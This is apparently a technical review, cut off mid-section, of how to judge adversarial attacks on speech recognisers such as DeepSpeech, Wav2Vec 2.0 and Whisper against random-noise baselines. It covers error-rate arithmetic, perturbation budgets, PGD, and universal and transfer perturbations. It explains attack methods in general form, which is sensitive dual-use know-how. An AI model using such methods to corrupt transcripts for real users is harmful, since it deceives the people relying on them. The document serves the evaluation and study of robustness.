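# Baselines for judging the strength of adversarial attacks on speech recognition

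## Speech recognisers, error rates and perturbations

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer. An adversarial attack on a speech recogniser adds a small signal to the recording, computed to make the transcript wrong while a human listener can still follow the speaker. Any added sound, even plain hiss, can cause mistakes. To show that the errors come from the signal's design, researchers therefore need to test random noise of the same size on the same recordings. The vocabulary comes from both speech engineering and security research, and the terms sometimes clash. ASR usually stands for automatic speech recognition, but Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, also use it for attack success rate.

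### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, a recogniser that cuts this list into 50 short frames per second and runs a neural network over them. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. The simplest decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. The frames "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" become "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's apart. The training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), does not require engineers to mark where each letter falls in the recording. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct text, so an attacker who wants to cause errors tries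 to increase this loss.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked Wav2Vec 2.0 in *Hearing the Unspoken*. This newer model learns from unlabelled speech before it trains on transcripts, but it still decodes with CTC. In OpenAI's Whisper, by contrast, an encoder condenses the recording and a decoder then produces the transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Xie and colleagues suggest that such a decoder can use context to override a damaged stretch of sound. Such a decoder can also produce text that corresponds to nothing in the recording, which matters when calculating error rates.

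### Counting errors

The word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript that is known to be right. It counts the words that the recogniser got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), under the alignment that gives the fewest errors, and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

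Suppose the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn of the kitten light on". Two words are wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The reference has 26 characters, counting spaces, and the output differs from it by six edits: one for the missing "f", two between "kitchen" and "kitten", and three for the space and the word "on". The CER is therefore 6/26, or 23%. It is much lower than the WER because "kitten" is spelled much like "kitchen", but the WER counts the whole word as wrong.

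If the speaker says "call home" and the recogniser outputs "call him at home now", the WER is 150%, because the output adds three words to a two-word reference. Only insertions can push the WER above 100%. A recogniser cannot replace and omit more words than the reference contains, so substitutions and deletions together contribute at most 100%, which is the score of an empty transcript. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attributes its values above 100% to both insertions and deletions, but deletions cannot have this effect. The highest WER in the main results of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) is 485.7%, from an encoder-decoder model under a loud attack, which means at least 3.8 inserted words for every word in the reference. Above 100%, the WER therefore mostly reflects how many extra words the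 model outputs, and scoring choices such as a cap can change it a lot.

### Perturbations and their size

The attacked recording is the original plus a perturbation, x + δ, added sample by sample. The attacker works within a budget, the largest perturbation that the rules of the experiment allow. One common budget is a peak bound, which limits the largest absolute sample value of δ (its L-infinity norm). Another is a minimum signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the perturbation, energy being the sum of the squared samples:

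$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy.

| SNR | Perturbation energy, relative to speech | Typical amplitude, relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 15 dB | about 1/32 | about 1/6 |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| 27 dB | about 1/500 | about 1/22 |
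| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

Published SNR figures are worth checking with this arithmetic. Doubling the amplitude of noise quadruples its energy, which should lower the SNR by 6 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reports an SNR of 10 to 14 dB for most recordings when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 7 to 11 dB when it is 0.2, a drop of only 3 dB.

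Signs and definitions vary too. Carlini and Wagner report a mean distortion of −31 dB, where a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. They compare the peaks of the perturbation and the original audio, not their energies, so this figure is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) offers a rule of thumb that noise does not disturb comprehension at an SNR of about 20 dB and goes unnoticed at 30 to 40 dB. However, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) cautions that SNR does not measure perceptible noise.

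### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript, so a higher WER against the true text means a stronger attack. A targeted attack aims for one particular sentence, so the attacker wants a low WER against that sentence, and *Dompteur* (2021) counts only 0% as success. A reader therefore has to check which text a WER was measured against. In the strongest targeted attack that Żelasko and colleagues ran on DeepSpeech 2, the WER was 102.4% against the true text and 5.1% against the attacker's sentence.

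Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since an adversary gains little by turning "sentence" into "sentense". Their objection is fair for a misspelling but weaker for a transcript with nine words in ten wrong. The comparison with noise also matters most for untargeted attacks, because nobody expects noise to produce a chosen sentence.

Two more terms describe how widely a perturbation works. A universal perturbation is one signal meant to work on any recording. Xie and colleagues made one by optimising three seconds of sound over a whole training set, then rescaled it to fit each test recording. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public models and applied them to fine-tuned versions of the same models, whose average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Transfer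 seems to depend heavily on how closely the models are related. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, a related CTC model, from about 2% to as much as 19%, while Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% on clean audio.

The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). In its untargeted form the attacker starts from the clean recording and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, shrinks the perturbation back into the budget if it has left it, and repeats:

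$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, g_t\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the shrinking operation, called projection. Under a peak bound, g is usually the sign of the gradient, so every sample moves by the same amount. Under an energy budget, g is the gradient scaled to unit length. Attacks with this name use very different amounts of computation. Żelasko and colleagues took 7 steps, Xie and colleagues took 40, and Nafez and colleagues took 50 with an adaptive step size. The fast gradient sign method is an older attack that takes a single full-size step and so needs less computation.

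### Why "60% WER under attack" cannot be judged

If a paper reports that an attack drove a recogniser to 60% WER, a reader first needs to know the clean WER. The Wav2Vec 2.0 model of Xie and colleagues has a clean WER of 2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 26% on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. A WER of 60% would be a rise of 58 points on LibriSpeech and 34 points on Common Voice.

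The figure also depends on the perturbation budget, so an author free to choose the budget can get more or less any number. Żelasko and colleagues used PGD to attack Espresso, an encoder-decoder model with a clean WER of 4.4%. They measured a WER of 4.7% at a peak bound of 0.0001, 22.6% at 0.01 and 97.3% at 0.1.

The same experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the damage undirected noise would have done anyway, because Żelasko and colleagues also ran both models on clean recordings with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. That noise is about the size of a PGD perturbation with a peak bound of 0.01. If anything, it has more energy, because 0.01 is the typical size of its samples but the maximum size of the attack's samples.

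| WER (%) | DeepSpeech 2 | Espresso |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| PGD, peak bound 0.01 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| PGD minus noise | 76.6 | 10.7 |

The last row is the excess error, the WER under attack minus the WER under random noise of the same size. For DeepSpeech 2, the optimisation causes nearly all of the damage. For Espresso, noise alone accounts for 7.5 of the 18.2 points that the attack seemed to add, about two fifths. The test set had only 100 recordings, so the decimals mean little. At a standard deviation of 0.1, noise alone raised the WER of both models to 70% or more, so an attack of that size with a WER of 60% would be less effective than random noise.

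In other experiments, white noise hardly changes the error rate. Xie and colleagues tested perturbations on LibriSpeech that were confined to a three-second window and held to 20 dB within it. With white noise, the word error rate (WER) stayed within 0.2% of the clean rate of about 2%, while their best attack raised it to 35.63%.

Noise at a different level from the attack is some help as a baseline if it is louder and does less harm. Nafez and colleagues mixed babble (many voices at once) into Polish recordings at 15 dB, which raised the WER of a fine-tuned Whisper model from 9.6% to 12.9%. Their transferred attack, at 27 dB, had roughly a sixteenth of the energy but raised the same model's WER to 86.7%. If much louder noise gave a high WER, the comparison would not show whether the attack was stronger than noise of its own size. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) lists the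 WER of Whisper models under white noise at 0 dB beside their WER under PGD at 35 and 40 dB. That noise has thousands of times the energy of the attack, so the WER under it measures robustness to noise and cannot serve as the attack's baseline.

### Three uses of random noise

Researchers add random noise to speech for three different purposes, and the resulting rows in a table can look much alike.

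To use noise as a baseline, researchers add it alone to the clean recording, at the same size as the attack, and subtract the resulting WER from the attack's WER. Only this use of noise isolates what the optimisation contributes. The 2026 paper *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* has a suitable set-up, because it calibrates Gaussian noise and PGD perturbations to the same SNR levels, from 0 to 40 dB.

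As a **defence**, usually called randomised smoothing, noise is added to all audio that reaches the recogniser, attacked or not, in the hope of masking the perturbation. In tests by Żelasko and colleagues on Espresso under the targeted attack, this raised the WER measured against the attacker's sentence from 4.0% to 24.7%. That WER reflects both the attack and the noise, so it is not a baseline. The noise figures in the table above come from the "clean" column of the same row of their results, which reflects noise alone. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) also adds noise to finished perturbations, to test how much disturbance the attack survives.

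Dong and colleagues add noise both to disarm attacks and to detect them, reasoning that slight noise leaves the transcript of normal speech unchanged. In their own example, however, DeepSpeech transcribed a clean sentence as "she had her dark suiting greacy wash water all year" and the same sentence with Gaussian noise as "she had redark sutin greacy watch water all yer", a WER of 50% against the first transcript. One sentence proves little about the average, but it is a reason to measure the effect of noise rather than assume there is none.

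Training a model on noisy recordings makes it more robust to noise, which changes the baseline. After Żelasko and colleagues trained Espresso this way, its WER was 5.6% both with and without Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The WER under PGD with a peak bound of 0.01 fell from 22.6% to 18.1%, but its excess over the noise baseline rose slightly, from 10.7 to 12.5 points, because the noise no longer raised the WER. A baseline measured on one model therefore does not carry over to another, even if the two differ only in their training data.

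## Why random noise is the first comparison

Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much the attack's direction matters. The direction is the pattern of rises and falls that the optimisation produced across the audio samples.

The comparison also separates two properties of a recogniser. Average-case robustness is how well it copes with a typical perturbation of a given size, and random noise measures it directly. Worst-case robustness is how well it copes with the most damaging perturbation of that size. An attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case robustness, because a stronger attack may exist.

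A model can be much more robust than another to random noise but no more robust to adversarial attacks. *There is more than one kind of robustness* compares the multilingual Whisper-small with a SpeechBrain model of similar size and clean accuracy, trained only on LibriSpeech. Under white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper's WER was 52.0% and the SpeechBrain model's was 89.1%. Under PGD at 35 dB, their WERs were 75.4% and 75.9%. The English-only Whisper-small had a somewhat lower WER under the attack, 67.2%, but its lead over the SpeechBrain model was still far smaller than under noise.

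### The first-order prediction

A short calculation predicts how much the direction should matter. Let x be a recording with d samples, L the recogniser's loss and g the gradient of the loss at x. For a small enough perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

The last term is the inner product of the gradient g and the perturbation δ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two and ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the energy.

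Suppose the budget allows a norm of e. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the perturbation points along the gradient. The best perturbation and the rise in loss that it causes are therefore

$$\delta^{*} = e\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g \cdot \delta^{*} = e\,\|g\|$$

Now take a perturbation of the same norm in a random direction, δ = e u, where u has length 1 and every direction is equally likely. The loss changes by e‖g‖ cos θ. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average change is zero. To find the spread, choose axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and

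$$\text{average change} = 0, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{e\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Ten seconds of sound at 16 kHz is 160,000 samples, and the square root of 160,000 is 400, so a typical random perturbation changes the loss by about 1/400 as much as the best one. Half the time, it lowers the loss. Keeping the best of a thousand random perturbations helps little, since it is only about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and raises the loss by about 0.8% as much as the attack does.

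A typical random perturbation would need an amplitude 400 times larger than the attack's to change the loss as much. This is a difference of 20 log₁₀ 400, or about 52 dB. The figure rises with the length of the recording, from 42 dB for one second to 57 dB for thirty seconds.

### The same calculation under a peak bound

Under a peak bound ε, the best perturbation moves every sample by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, or ε‖g‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the gain for a linear model as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The gain grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no input moves by more than ε. Nafez and colleagues apply the general rule to speech recognisers.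 If the budget limits the p-norm of the perturbation to ε, the gain is ε times the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An energy budget has p = q = 2, and a peak bound has p = ∞ and q = 1.

The natural random counterpart moves every sample by +ε or −ε on the toss of a coin. Its average effect is again zero, and its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary norm. The predicted advantage of the attack is therefore

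$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \le \sqrt{d}$$

This ratio depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the recording. For ten seconds of sound, it is 400, or 52 dB again, if all the entries have the same absolute value, and about 319, or 50 dB, if they follow a normal distribution. If only 1% of the samples affect the loss, and all of those equally, it drops to 40, or 32 dB, because a peak bound stops the attacker from concentrating the perturbation on those samples. An energy budget allows this, so the factor of √d holds there for any gradient.

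The type of noise matters too. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε satisfies the same peak bound as the coin-toss noise but has a third of the energy, so using it as the baseline would add 4.8 dB to the attack's apparent advantage.

### Where the prediction fails

The calculation applies to the loss, but researchers report the WER. Noise that raises the loss on one word and lowers it on another can leave the total loss unchanged and still raise the WER, because lowering the loss on a word that was already right doesn't make up for a new error. As a rough correction, suppose that the recogniser decides each word from its own stretch of sound. The predicted advantage then depends on the number of samples per word. With 25 words in ten seconds, that is 6,400 samples, whose square root is 80, so the predicted advantage falls from 52 to 38 dB. This is close to the gap of roughly 40 dB in *There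 is more than one kind of robustness*, where six of the nine Whisper models had nearly the same WER under white noise at 0 dB as under PGD at 40 dB. The agreement is probably partly luck, since noise as loud as the speech also does harm in other ways.

Recognisers are also not linear. If the loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and one step of PGD would do as well as fifty. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' linear assumption on image networks, which are made up of many linear pieces. The direction used by the fast gradient sign method crossed many pieces, typically more than a random direction did, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. However, the loss can still be nearly linear if its slope changes only slightly from piece to piece, so the number of pieces does not show how far off the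 linear prediction is.

Nafez and colleagues accept that the approximation can fail for large perturbations, but argue from earlier work that first-order effects dominate at their budget of 27 dB. Anyone with the gradient can check this on their own recogniser by comparing the predicted rise in loss with the measured rise at the experiment's budget.

The next term of the expansion shows what the linear one leaves out. It is half of δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Over random directions it averages

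$$\frac{e^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2d}$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Since the first-order average is zero, any average rise in loss under random noise comes from this term and higher ones. It also grows faster with size. Making a perturbation 10 dB louder multiplies this term by ten but the attack's first-order gain by only 3.2. As long as the expansion holds and this term is positive, the attack's relative advantage over noise therefore tends to be largest at small budgets.

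For loud noise, the expansion is no longer useful, because loud noise masks speech by covering the quieter sounds. Hiss can hide a soft "f" whatever the exact waveform of the hiss, so almost any draw of the noise will have this effect, and alignment with the gradient is irrelevant. For an attack at an SNR of 40 dB, the first-order prediction is that random noise would need an SNR of −12 dB, or 16 times the energy of the speech, to match it. Noise that loud would drown out much of the speech, so the harm would come mainly from masking. The calculation is a good reason to expect little harm from quiet noise, but the baseline itself has to be measured.

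### The comparison in image recognition

The comparison with random noise dates from the start of research on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that made a network misread a handwritten digit. They used images from MNIST, a standard collection in which each digit has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data. They computed perturbations on the first network, tested them on both, and included Gaussian noise of nearly the same size for comparison, measuring size as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

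| Change to the test images | Size | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Computed on A | 0.062 | 100 | 5.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Computed on A, then amplified | 0.1 | 100 | 43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The noise rows hardly matter for network A, because nobody would attribute a 100% error rate to chance. They are more useful for B, where the attack is transferred from another network. The error rate there is low, at 5.9%, but noise of the same size gives only 2.4%, so the perturbation still has some effect on a network trained on different images.

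Szegedy and colleagues also tried much louder noise. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. That noise is about 16 times the size of the perturbations that reduced accuracy to zero, or 24 dB louder. The first-order prediction for 784 pixels is a factor of 28, or 29 dB, which is reasonably close to this result.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the examples fill broad regions, and that any direction with a positive inner product with the gradient can produce one if the step is large enough. They moved an image of one digit along the direction of their attack and found that the network's answer stayed wrong over a wide, unbroken range of step sizes. On their account, random noise is weak because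 its expected inner product with any fixed vector is zero. This explanation is more useful for running a baseline because it can be used to predict how much louder than the attack the noise must be to have the same effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used noise as a control when testing a defence. Their fast gradient sign attack, with a peak bound ε of 0.25, caused an error rate of 89.4% on an MNIST network. Training on attacked images cut this to 17.9%. Training on images with noise under the same peak bound gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% when each pixel was randomly changed by +ε or −ε and 90.4% when the noise was uniform.

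### From random to adversarial noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned the square-root rule into a theorem about a classifier's decisions, which are closer to recognition errors than the loss is. Let r* be the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Now restrict the attacker to combinations of m directions drawn at random, and let r_S be the smallest perturbation that still works. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

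$$\|r_S\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^{*}\|$$

If m equals d, the attacker is unrestricted. If m is 1, the attacker has only one random direction, and the factor is √d as before. Fawzi and colleagues call the cases in between semi-random noise. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times larger than an unrestricted attacker does. So a perturbation can be mostly random and still be far more harmful than pure noise.

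The rule is much less precise for pure noise than for semi-random noise. In the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the theorem's limits are within about 15% of the formula once m reaches 250. For pure noise, where m = 1, they range from 0.3 to 33 times √d ‖r*‖. For a ten-second recording, the formula's 52 dB becomes a range of 42 to 82 dB. The range is this wide because a single random direction may be almost perpendicular to the gradient. The theorem also allows the perturbation to point either way along its line, whereas real noise points the wrong way half the time.

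For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires the boundary between two answers to be nearly flat. With m = 1 and 160,000 inputs, its constants require a radius of curvature almost a billion times the distance to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments on four image networks, the average result was within 10% of the formula. But those averages only cover values of m down to d/100, so they are good evidence for semi-random noise and weaker evidence for the purely random noise used as a baseline.

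*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise in which neighbouring values are correlated. For linear classifiers with random weights, it again finds a factor of √d. A trained recogniser's weights are not random, so noise concentrated in the frequency bands it is most sensitive to could do more harm than white noise of the same energy.

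### Universal perturbations have a smaller advantage

A universal perturbation cannot follow the gradient of each input, so its advantage over noise should be smaller than that of a perturbation computed for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with random noise on CaffeNet, an image classifier. They set the perturbation's norm at 2,000, against about 50,000 for an average image, an SNR of 28 dB. Their universal perturbation changed the classifier's answer on 85% of images, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm.

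Fawzi and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the answer on most single images. Dividing by √d, which they put at about 400 for these images and which is nearly the same for ten seconds of speech, gives a norm of about 50 for the smallest perturbation made for one image. The universal perturbation is some 32 dB louder than that, but 20 dB quieter than the noise. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) found a smaller gap between the universal perturbation and noise on another set of images, where changing 40% of the answers took a norm of 2,000 for the universal perturbation and 10,000 for a random vector, a difference of 14 dB. A universal attack on speech that beats noise by 15 or 20 dB should therefore not count as weak just because the first-order prediction is 52 dB.

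Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also concluded from this gap that many images share directions that change the answer. If those directions were unrelated from one image to the next, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise, but it is much smaller. To test this, they collected the smallest perturbation that changed the answer for each of many images, found the 100 directions that best summarised these perturbations, and drew a random combination of those directions with a norm of 2,000. It changed the answer on 38% of new images, with no search for the best combination. That was 28 percentage points more than ordinary noise, compared with 75 points more for the universal perturbation.

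## Matching the noise to the perturbation in size

Random noise and an attack can be the same size by one measure but differ by more than 10 dB by another. Papers on speech attacks use at least four measures, so anyone running a noise baseline has to choose one to match, and readers have to find out which one the authors chose.

### The measures in use

A peak bound ε is the easiest budget to enforce, because the attacker only has to clip each sample of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. Its value depends on how the software stores sound. Some papers scale samples to between −1 and 1, while others use the whole numbers of 16-bit audio, from −32,768 to 32,767. A bound of 100 in 16-bit units is about 0.003 on the other scale. Bounds also vary widely. *WaveGuard* (2021), which tests audio transformations as a defence for DeepSpeech, cites earlier attacks with maximum distortions of 100 and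 400, and uses 500, 1,000 and 4,000 for its own. The range from 100 to 4,000 is 32 dB.

The energy of a perturbation depends on its duration as well as its loudness. Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, limited the norm to 0.1 for one-second spoken commands. That norm gives a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 0.0008 over one second (16,000 samples), but 0.00025 over ten seconds, which is 10 dB quieter. A limit on the norm therefore corresponds to a single RMS value only if all the recordings are the same length, as theirs were. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, instead minimised the RMS value, expressed in decibels. They call this the sound pressure level, but it is computed from the samples alone, so it doesn't measure the pressure at a listener's ear. It also doesn't account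 for how loud the speech is.

The SNR does take account of the speech. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) calculates it as 10 log₁₀ of a ratio of mean powers, and *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses 20 log₁₀ of a ratio of norms. These formulas give the same number if both signals cover the same samples. But the signal in the numerator can differ. The 2025 paper attacks systems that clean up noisy speech, and it compares the perturbation with the whole noisy mixture, so background noise counts as signal.

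The SNR also depends on how much of the recording it is measured over. Xie and colleagues held their perturbation to an SNR of 20 dB within a three-second window. The same perturbation would have an SNR of about 25 dB if measured over a ten-second recording of even loudness.

*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs, reports a scale-invariant SNR. This measure rescales the clean speech to fit the attacked recording as closely as possible and counts only the remainder as noise. For random noise, the result is close to the ordinary SNR because the noise is almost uncorrelated with the speech. For an attack that partly cancels the speech, the two can differ greatly. For example, a perturbation that only halved the volume would have an ordinary SNR of 6 dB and an infinite scale-invariant SNR.

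The *SoundBreak* results also show why attacks must be matched in size before they are compared. One attack raised Whisper's WER by 97 points at −11.5 dB, with a perturbation that had about 14 times the energy of the speech. Another, aimed at the model's audio encoder, raised it by 96 points at −1.8 dB. The paper concludes that the encoder attack exploits structure in the model rather than relying on brute force. A third attack in the same table is better evidence for this, because it was nearly the same size as the encoder attack (−1.0 dB) but raised the WER by only 10 points.

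The remaining measure is the peak-based relative loudness of Carlini and Wagner:

$$D = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

Carlini and Wagner's formula has no absolute value signs, so taken literally it would count only positive samples. Vadillo and Santana add them. *WaveGuard* and *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) still used the measure three years later. Carlini and Wagner conceded that it might not be a perfect measure of distortion. Its main weakness is that it depends on one sample from each signal. If a recording peaks at 0.1 apart from a single click at 1.0, the click makes any perturbation look 20 dB quieter.

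*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) proposes reporting the average absolute sample value as well as the peak, with separate averages for the speech and for the background before and after it. The paper applies both measures to the same universal perturbations. By the peak measure, the perturbation was below −32 dB, a level earlier papers had treated as acceptable, in about nine in ten recordings or more in every class except silence. By the average measure, the perturbation outside the speech was above −32 dB in most recordings and above −20 dB in about half.

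The measures can rank two perturbations in opposite orders of loudness. *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, a web page of sound clips, gives two figures for each clip. In one clip, the perturbation is at −30 dB by the peak measure and −13 dB by the measure the page proposes. In another, it is quieter by the peak measure, at −35 dB, but louder by the proposed one, at −8 dB.

### Converting one measure into another

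The link between peak-based and energy-based measures is the crest factor, the peak of a signal divided by its RMS value. Let C_x be the crest factor of the speech and C_δ that of the perturbation, both in decibels. Then

$$\text{SNR} = -D - C_x + C_\delta$$

If two perturbations have the same relative loudness on the same recording, their SNRs differ by as much as their crest factors do, and this difference can be large.

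In a saturated perturbation, every sample is at +ε or −ε, so the RMS value equals the peak and the crest factor is 0 dB. Random-sign noise, used in the first-order calculation, is also saturated. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε has a third of the energy, so its crest factor is 4.8 dB.

Gaussian noise has no fixed maximum, so its peak depends on the number of samples. Among 150,000 samples, a little over nine seconds, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, which gives a crest factor of about 13 dB. The crest factor is about 12 dB for one second of sound and nearly 14 dB for thirty seconds.

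The table below applies this to speech with an RMS value of 0.06 and a peak of 0.5, under a peak bound of 0.005.

| Perturbation (150,000 samples) | RMS | Peak | SNR (dB) | Relative loudness (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated attack | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 21.6 | −40.0 |
| Random-sign noise at the bound | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 21.6 | −40.0 |
| Uniform noise within the bound | 0.0029 | 0.005 | 26.4 | −40.0 |
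| Uniform noise with the attack's energy | 0.0050 | 0.009 | 21.6 | −35.2 |
| Gaussian noise with the attack's energy | 0.0050 | 0.023 | 21.6 | −26.7 |
| Gaussian noise with the attack's peak | 0.0011 | 0.005 | 34.8 | −40.0 |

Of the five kinds of noise, only random-sign noise matches the attack in both peak and energy. Gaussian noise with the same peak as the attack has about a twentieth of its energy, so it is a very weak baseline. Clipping the Gaussian noise only partly solves this, because if the noise starts with a standard deviation equal to the bound, about a third of the samples exceed the bound, and clipping them removes 2.9 dB of energy.

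The same formula shows why converting a published relative loudness into an SNR requires the audio. For speech like that in the table, the mean of −31 dB that Carlini and Wagner report would correspond to an SNR of about 13 dB if the perturbation were saturated, and 26 dB if it had the crest factor of Gaussian noise. Their attack limits the peak but also penalises energy, so the perturbation is probably not saturated.

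Most attacks under a peak bound fall between saturated and uniform. If half the samples were at the bound and the rest were spread evenly within it, the energy would be 1.8 dB below that of a saturated perturbation. Anyone who has the perturbation can calculate its energy directly.

### Setting the noise level

For an attack under a peak bound, the best default is random-sign noise at the full bound. This noise has as much energy as the bound allows, so the attack's advantage can't come from being louder, in peak or in energy. If the attack doesn't reach the bound at every sample, the noise is somewhat louder than the attack, which makes the comparison conservative. A second run with the noise amplitude set to the attack's RMS value matches the energy exactly and still respects the bound. For an attack limited by energy or SNR, there is no peak to match, so Gaussian noise scaled to the attack's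 RMS value is enough.

The noise should be scaled separately for each recording. If an attack has an SNR of 10 dB on half the recordings and 30 dB on the other half, adding noise at 20 dB to all of them would match the average SNR but not the SNR of any recording. These mismatches would not cancel out, because noise at 10 dB can do much more harm than noise at 20 dB, while noise at 30 dB may do almost none. Spreads this wide do occur in practice, as in Carlini and Wagner's work, where the 95% interval of relative loudness ran from −15 to −45 dB.

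Part of the spread comes from differences in loudness between recordings. With a fixed bound of 0.005, a saturated perturbation has an SNR of 21.6 dB on speech with an RMS value of 0.06 but only 1.6 dB on speech ten times quieter. Some attackers avoid this by adjusting the bound to each recording. Nafez and colleagues, for example, converted their minimum SNR of 27 dB into a peak bound equal to the speech's RMS value divided by 22.4.

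The attack algorithm can add to the spread in perturbation size. The attack in *WaveGuard* starts from a given bound and multiplies it by 0.8 each time it succeeds. After five successes, a bound of 500 has shrunk to 164, and noise at the original bound would be almost 10 dB too loud. The noise should therefore match the final perturbation rather than the initial bound.

A paper should report both the bound and the SNR achieved, for the attack and for the noise. The SNR should be measured on the audio that the recogniser receives, because clipping to the valid range and rounding to 16 bits can change the perturbation slightly. The spread of SNRs across recordings is also worth reporting. Readers can then see that the energies do not match if the mean SNRs of the attack and the noise differ by several decibels.

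Testing the noise at several levels makes an exact match less important. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020), which attacks systems that identify who is speaking, tests Gaussian noise at five levels and plots the error rate against SNR. The universal perturbations generally did better than the noise, but above 52 dB the longest ones, at 600 milliseconds, could do worse than the noise, which a single comparison at 40 dB would not have revealed. The paper attributes their weaker results to too little training.

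### A worked case: universal perturbations on DeepSpeech

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, compared their attack with noise that had the same peak amplitude. They computed a universal perturbation for DeepSpeech from 5,000 Common Voice recordings and tested it on held-out ones. The perturbation was 150,000 samples long, so they truncated it for shorter recordings and padded it with zeros for longer ones.

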